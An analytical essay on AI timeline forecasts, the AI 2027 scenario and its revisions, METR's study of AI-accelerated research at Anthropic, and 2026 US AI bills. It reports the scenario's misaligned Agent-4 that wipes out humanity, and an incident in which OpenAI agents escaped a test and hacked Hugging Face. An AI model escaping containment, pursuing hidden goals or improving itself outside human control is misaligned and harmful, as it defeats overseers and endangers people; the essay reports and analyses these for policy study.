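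His verdict on company leaders is generous: what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of the five forecasts it has settled as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two verdicts are partly compatible, because a scorecard counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even though its timing was only slightly off. The Ledger is also unsigned and collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are the most likely to fail. Even *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the actual pace at roughly 65% to 75% of the predicted one.

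Todd's ranking is based on eighteen months in which almost all of AI's abilities improved, so people who habitually expect the most progress will look like the best forecasters. Simon and Minsky had the same habit, and a similar ranking in the 1960s would have put them at the bottom.

### Why benchmarks and the economy diverge

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he found none. This is consistent with the rapid growth elsewhere because AI still accounts for a small part of the economy. If AI helps with 5.7% of work and saves a quarter of the time spent on it, the economy saves about 1.4% of its working hours. That gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth over several years. AI revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of US GDP. At last year's growth rate, it would pass $2 trillion within two years, so the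 effect could not stay small for long unless growth slowed.

Benchmarks are also easier to predict than economies. A benchmark has a published history that a forecaster can extend, and AI companies train their models to do well on it. Its tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback. Epoch AI notes that real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a good score on RE-Bench does not show that a model can do a researcher's job. Even a model that can do the job does not affect output until a firm buys it, reorganises the work around it and accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

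In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote years before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his forecasts about politics and culture failed. Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by taking steady trends in computing seriously, and that this method helps little in predicting elections or wars.

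This matters because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament treated ability and effect as very different things. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster afterwards gave a 13% chance, by 2070, of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly, but only a 3.8% chance of AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The experts saw a proportionally smaller gap, giving 25% and 16%. Events have so far tested only forecasts of AI's abilities and early sales, so they have done almost nothing to settle this disagreement.

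### Why underestimates attract less blame

Underestimates are often anonymous, while a false alarm usually has an author, a date and a quotation that critics can repeat. Nobody will track down the researchers behind the 2054 median, and many other people who expected little never said so. An underestimate is also proved wrong before its deadline, by an event that draws attention away from the forecast. Since almost everyone made the same mistake, few people are in a position to mock it.

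A forecaster who cares about his reputation has a reason to choose a late date for AI's arrival. He looks foolish alone if he names an early date and it passes, whereas if AI arrives sooner than he predicted, his colleagues will have been surprised too. Forecasters probably lose this protection when a surprise kills people, as happened to the officials who gave no warning before the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz. AI's recent surprises have mostly been mathematical results and sales figures, so the protection probably still holds.

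For policy, underestimating AI progress can do more harm than overestimating it. If a government needs five years to set up a regulator and expects some dangerous ability in 2054, it can reasonably wait until 2049. If the ability arrives in 2026, the government can't recover the lost time, however much it spends. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100–180 million, but companies were already spending that much by 2023. Officials who had used the forecast to plan their oversight of the largest models would have set the wrong budget and expected training runs of this size about seven years too late.

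But preparing too early also has drawbacks, and how serious they are depends on what officials do. A crash programme to replace oil in 2005 would have wasted a lot of money, and China's birth limits did harm that no later correction could undo. Hiring people who can test AI models is cheap by comparison, and a government can stop if progress stalls.

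## How the AI 2027 scenario was framed, read and revised

The group behind *AI 2027* has publicly changed its forecasts at least five times since April 2025, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. Newspapers, critics and a White House adviser reacted to changes in a date the group had never been confident in.

### The story and its two endings

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland topped the all-time rankings of a forecasting programme at the RAND research institute, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft to make it more engaging.

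In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. It uses its models for AI research. Better models speed up the research, which produces still better models. During 2027, this loop takes OpenBrain from fully automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Competitors are only three to nine months behind, so the company could lose its lead by pausing. Then its staff catch one of the models, Agent-4, pursuing goals of its own, and a committee has to decide what to do.

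In The Independent's summary of the "race" ending, the company presses on, and by about 2030 the AI has wiped out humanity, which it sees as a potential threat. The authors wrote this ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they included numbers that readers could check long before the scenario's final year, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. They also forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling.

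But a story with so much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors chose the most likely answer to each big question, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. He gave their guess about the AI's exact goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If five independent details each had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about 0.03%.

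Early critics objected to many parts of the scenario, from its treatment of China to its timelines model, and Steve Newman attacked the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, he pointed out that they expected superintelligence to take about a hundred years without AI's help, and had compressed this into about one. Such a speedup requires every part of the research to go faster, because if a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that an AI better than the best human researchers could take over all their tasks, however varied. He conceded that it would still need computer time for experiments, and that this could be a serious limit. The same disagreement resumed in November 2026 and drew on data.

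### What the year in the title meant

The scenario follows the most likely path, on which nothing interrupts progress. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each will probably not happen, so the most likely path includes none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and any of them could delay AI. The authors gave this as one reason why their median was later than their mode.

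Here is an invented forecast with the same kind of shape:

| Year | Chance that the AI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 18% | 25% |
| 2028 | 13% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031–2040 | 2.4% a year | 80% by 2040 |
| Later or never | 20% | |

Suppose a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for the AI to arrive, gives 2030 as his median, and is 75% sure that it won't arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, the outcome is the one he expected, but anyone who took a title like *AI 2027* for the forecast would say he had been wrong.

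The median also moves as time passes. Suppose 2026 and 2027 go by without the AI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining 75 points of probability must now total 100, so the chance for each later year rises by a third and the median moves to 2033. He hasn't changed his mind about how AI develops, but a newspaper could truthfully report that he had pushed his forecast back three years.

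Real forecasts can be much more lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland gave a 10% chance of this by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is less than three years after his 10% date and more than forty years before his 90% date. A title can't convey such a range, and naming a single year in it suggests that the forecast has no range.

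### Later, then sooner

The group uses two more milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group treats it as equivalent to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table combines the group's quarterly updates with the old forecasts listed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

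| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
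| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. In 2018 Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070 for AGI, and by December 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's forecast was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 when the scenario came out.

Lifland chose later dates in 2025 partly because the group had corrected its model. One critic had complained that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The group replied that the model was never meant for such a starting point, but admitted building this part of it in a "quick-and-dirty way".

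In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They explained that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every 4 months, this second change, which was a personal judgement, brings the automated coder forward by about six months, more than a third of his total revision.

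In August the group added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, AI makes programmers u times as fast, and u − 1 doubles every five months. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 and expected an automated coder when it reached 20. For that, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. His starting value was a compromise between two estimates. A METR study had found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

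### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July further data suggested 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The result depends on the averaging method. Their preferred method, which groups similar predictions together, gave 58–66%, while a plain average of all the predictions gave 75%. To their credit, they chose the method that made them look worse.

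AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

The AI 2027 forecasters' grade on time horizons was more generous. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their public graph, which contained an error. Readers who had trusted that graph could fairly judge the forecast by the lower figure.

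The scenario predicted that progress from automated coding to superintelligence would span 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from the summer of 2027 to the end of 2028. On this evidence, events were behind the scenario's schedule, but not by enough to refute it.

### Headlines about a delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The AI critic Gary Marcus treated this as a surrender. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus had always said that the future would almost certainly not unfold as the scenario described, which is true but applies to any story this detailed.

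He also wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's new forecast doesn't support that claim. The invented forecast above has the same 2030 median, yet it gives a 38% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends.

Newspapers covered the story after the group published a new forecasting model at the end of December. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the *Guardian*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues had moved their forecast for automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to 2034.

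The AI Futures Project objected that journalists had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with its new model's central estimate. The default settings on the model's website were also Lifland's, but several newspapers presented the results as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. But the group accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. Seven months after publishing the scenario, it had added a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

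The April and August updates drew a modest response, with 165 and 118 likes on the group's blog. The April update's subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The November 2026 reversal came mainly from one study. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine its internal data for about eleven weeks and interview its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies let it use their models for free.

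METR used an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the latter figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation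 is right, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. METR settled on a speedup of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

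Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is four-fifths of the way from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They calculated that the speedup put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had found that the world was behind the scenario, but the two findings are compatible because most of the August grading covered public benchmarks and company finances, while METR looked at the speed of research inside one company.

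The group then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gave a date before the end of 2027. Extending the speedups that employees reported gave mid-2028, and a fuller model adjusted to match METR's estimate gave February 2027. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

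### Whether faster research means superintelligence

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computer time for experiments. If these matter equally and computer time follows its previous trend, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra thought the true figure might be about ten, compared with the roughly twelve that Anthropic's employees had reported.

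Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, largely confirmed METR's findings at first and then changed his mind. He argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the study bears only on the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon do AI research, but expect it to need data from other fields before it can match experts in everything, so METR's findings should not change their minds. This objection is sound, but it applies only to the forecast of top-expert-dominating AI, not to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

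Tadepalli's next objection concerns the computers used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computer time. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that allowing for this extra computer time cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Even if AI caused the extra spending on computers, a company can't expand its data centres as quickly as it can improve its software, so if he is right, the loop will gather speed more slowly than Cotra fears.

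Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become seven or twelve times as productive. The twelve came from informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, in which people answered with emoji. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

If AI made labour seven times as productive, progress would be 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of its experimental computing power would slow Anthropic's progress by the same factor. He suspects its researchers would not say that AI was worth that much to them. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that the newest models made them about 1.3 times as productive as they were with GPT-5.2, which leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already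 gave.

Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although many people thought its internal models were weaker than theirs. If help from AI were decisive, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

These objections most weaken the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. If whatever caused the recent pace of progress continues, extending that pace gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

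### The November reversal

Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, grief and anger, and 新智元 said in a headline that he had changed his position. Croxton (2026) reported the news in *‘I was seriously wrong’* for Defense One, an American site about military policy, with a headline claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase "as soon as" is accurate, but it gives only the early end of the range.

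In January the authors complained that journalists ignored their uncertainty, but in November they did much the same when they subtitled their own update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares their fears, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and advised against any plan that would work only if it came that year or only if it didn't. He had already argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the news should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

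### Honesty or unreliability

There is no good evidence on how the public or officials judge a forecaster who keeps revising. Most reactions to *AI 2027* come from people who already had a view of it. Marcus, who had opposed the scenario from the start, saw the later dates as proof that he was right, while followers of the group's blog thanked the forecasters for the changes. Krishnan's anger is more informative, because it suggests that at least one official had taken the year in the title as a promise. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, people who saw probabilities lost less trust after a wrong forecast, but few newspaper readers would have seen the group's probabilities.

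Whether the revisions were reasonable is easier to assess. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of his next revision, because he could have made it already. Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. A median also tends to move later as time passes without AGI, so he was probably too slow to respond to progress. Since April 2025, he has moved his median in both directions.

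Revisions can also be too large. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the squared changes in a consistent forecaster's probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's first probability. If p is 50%, the average total is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, then to 30% has already reached 0.34 and is probably reacting to noise. The medians in the table don't show whether Kokotajlo and Lifland revised too much, because the milestone changes from row to row.

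The authors published their old forecasts and their errors, and graded themselves by the harsher method. That record is evidence of their honesty, but it gives less reason to rely on their dates. In January 2026, an official planning around Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI would have thought he had almost five years. By November, Kokotajlo thought there might be little more than one year left.

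## Who uses AI timelines in politics, and for what

The same short timeline can support opposite policies. If AI that outdoes the best experts is two years away, a company can argue for building power stations faster, a security official for building the AI before China does, and a safety advocate for slowing all developers down. People who think such AI is much further off often argue for leaving the industry alone.

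### What the AI companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on an AI Action Plan. In its March submission, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. It wanted the government to test models for security risks, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. The date looks much less fanciful now that AI has solved Millennium Prize problems.

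OpenAI relied less on a date, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In its submission, OpenAI stressed competition from China, where DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and warned that America's lead was narrowing. It asked for relief from hundreds of proposed state laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and help with data centres. Google also wanted the federal government to override state laws.

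In May 2023 Altman recommended to a Senate committee that the government create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. He didn't expect AGI any later than before, so longer timelines can't explain the change. Chinese competition had become more serious, which is a legitimate reason to change his position. But the new position also spared his company cost and delay, so it comes close to elite capture.

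Anthropic's 2025 submission passes the capture test more easily, because the company gave its own date and asked for oversight of its own models. Some of its requests still served its interests, such as export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026, looks worse. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block. Anthropic was saying at the time that the risks were growing. If Hashim read the draft correctly, the company was also asking for weaker regulation, from which it stood to gain.

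Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published stricter principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside evaluators with employee-level access and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people. Lawmakers can test Amodei's sincerity by checking whether his lobbyists support a bill that contains these principles.

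### The race with China

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His answer was consistent with the scenario, in which fear of losing a short lead pushes the leading AI company towards disaster.

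Others in Washington had already decided that the United States should race to build AGI. In November 2024 the first recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI within about four years and that national security required the United States to lead.

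Many of the people who first warned about AGI wanted countries to slow down together. The commission agreed that AGI would be decisive but wanted to build it first instead, which would benefit the agencies and contractors running the programme. That fits the definition of capture, but the commission also had a military reason. If AGI would give a country a large military advantage, a government that distrusts China has grounds to want it first, regardless of who profits.

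The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few officials were talking about AGI. Short timelines therefore did not create the policy of competing with China. Later forecasts gave officials another argument for a policy they were already pursuing, much as Song Jian's population projections may have done for China's leaders.

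### What safety advocates asked for

By the autumn of 2026, safety advocates based their arguments mostly on recent events. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government safety standards, independent audits of the most advanced models, and continued freedom for states to go further. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and incidents from that summer involving groups of AI agents, and gave no date for AGI.

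Others wanted to control the pace of development. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Scott Wiener's office announced that the sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois had jointly asked companies to make an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research caught up. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

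Advocates also gain donations and influence from alarm, but most still call for the remedy that came with the original warning. They are more open to criticism for stretching the evidence. The signatories of the September letter thought it should "now be clear" that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. Agents escaping a test and hacking another company is good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain them, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. That depends on the capabilities and goals of later systems.

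### Missed dates as an argument against rules

David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, the best models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He called this a best-case scenario, because competition would stop any one company from gaining too much power.

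Sacks had some evidence for the last point, but no deadline had passed. *AI 2027* put the runaway progress in 2027, and in its scenario the leading company was never more than nine months ahead before then. Sacks had in effect moved the forecast's date earlier so that he could declare it a failure. This helped an administration that wanted few rules and the technology investors among whom he had made his career. The capture test therefore counts against him too, even though he was rejecting the claim.

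Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, has instead argued that the danger is far off. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. If the danger is decades away, rules written now will probably not suit the technology that eventually poses it, and will slow useful work in the meantime. This argument is reasonable if the timeline is right, but a long timeline can be badly wrong, like the researchers' forecast that AI would solve a major mathematical problem in 2054.

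People who expect AGI to take a long time can still support regulation. Gary Marcus, who has long thought AGI is far off, appeared beside Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing and also called for an AI agency. He was worried about misinformation and unreliable systems, which were already causing problems.

### The charge that scenarios are marketing

When *AI 2027* came out, Marcus called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that the companies want investors to believe AGI is imminent so that they can raise enormous sums, and that gripping fiction by outsiders distracts readers from the flaws in the companies' own stories. In November 2025 he added that the United States had built its entire national policy around an idea without a sound basis. He blamed popular podcasts, which he thought had given the White House talking points and refused to let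 him reply.

Marcus was mainly describing the scenario's effect, and a story in which AI conquers the world does make AI sound powerful. People can advertise a product without meaning to, and the charge doesn't fit the motives of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth.

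A forecast can also help a company and still be true. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, then by Bayes' rule the announcement shouldn't change our estimate of how likely that is. We should rely instead on evidence the company doesn't control, such as outside tests. The company's self-interest isn't proof that AGI is far away, either.

Marcus's claim about national policy is the hardest part to accept. Sacks publicly rejected the idea of a rapid take-off to AGI, yet the administration kept promoting data centres and fighting state AI laws. Its policy evidently didn't depend on believing AGI was imminent. Investors may have relied on that belief more, at least until AI companies had large revenues.

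### Why forecasts rarely turned into policy

In *Powerless Predictions* (May 2025), Anton Leicht made nearly the opposite complaint to Marcus's. He thought that forecasts of AI progress were often right about the general direction but had hardly affected even the policy work of people close to the forecasters. In his view, some people studied timelines and others wrote and promoted policies, but almost nobody worked out what the timeline findings meant for policy.

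Leicht gave four examples from 2023 and 2024. Advocates worked on international safety summits without foreseeing that governments would come to see AI mainly as a source of growth, and France turned its summit away from safety. They allied closely with one political party, and the next president repealed Biden's executive order on AI. They exaggerated how much harm existing models could do, and lost credibility when companies made those models reasonably hard to misuse. They also wrote laws that relied on thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. As methods improve, a model below such a threshold can match an older one above it, and he thinks this growing imprecision contributed to the governor's veto of SB 1047.

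The last example supports him best, because forecasters had studied gains in training efficiency and could have warned the bill's drafters. The first two required political forecasts, and AI forecasters have a poor record with those. Advocates probably would not have learned what France would do by communicating better with forecasters.

Leicht also argued that AI policy changes mainly during short windows, such as those opened by the first major misuse or the first obvious wave of job losses, because at other times commercial and geopolitical pressure outweighs clever advocacy. Groups therefore have to have a proposal ready, and be known for caring about the subject, before the window opens.

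Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has led its policy work, described the same difficulty in 2025 from the official's point of view. He imagined a senior policymaker who starts the day thinking about a land war in Europe, rising prices, a possible conflict with China and seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the policymaker that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless the government acts now. Clark thought people who talk like this often don't notice how crazy they sound.

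He pointed out that even a policymaker who acts gets little reward. If the policy works, it prevents a catastrophe that most people never knew about and many of the rest never expected. It is hard to tell whether the policy helped. When the policymaker goes back to the experts, they say the measures were the minimum and have only gained some time. This is how the self-defeating warning becomes a problem for elected politicians, who have to explain to voters what their money achieved.

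Clark works for a company with a stake in how officials respond, but his account fits the behaviour of officials who had heard about peak oil and still prepared no strategy for it. It also suggests that officials' reluctance may not last. In March 2020, governments that had regarded national lockdowns as unthinkable imposed them within a few weeks because hospitals were filling up.

### The bills of 2026

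On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within two days House members had proposed two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest developers.

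*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion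 draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first to address the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

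### What moved the sponsors

The sponsors' own explanations mention incidents, warnings and progress in different proportions.

| Bill | Sponsors | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | The Hugging Face attack; the hacking ability of Anthropic's models |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan | Rapid progress; one national standard in place of differing state rules |
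| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | George Whitesides and others | A warning from employees of AI companies |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Adam Schiff | Expert warnings, agents out of control, and unexpectedly fast progress, in a September post |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Incidents; expert warnings; companies writing their own rules |

Lieu and Moran gave the most weight to events. Ted Lieu's office said that the danger was "no longer theoretical" and that the bill addressed two recent incidents. In the second, the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because they were too good at hacking. Moran made a more general argument in a statement to Roll Call (2026), saying that AI would and should keep advancing but that people had to remain able to control it.

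The hack cannot have caused the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft law on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a complicated bill takes more than two days to write. In July, Obernolte gave as his reason that AI was "advancing rapidly", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The hack drew attention to the bill, as Kingdon's account would predict for a proposal that was ready when the policy window opened.

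The hack may also have changed what Congress would accept. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, whereas none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. But voters were also growing more worried about AI, and the midterm elections came in between, so the change can't be attributed to the hack alone.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act comes closest to being a bill prompted by a forecast. Whitesides's office described it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who wanted the government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, though self-improving AI had not yet caused a disaster.

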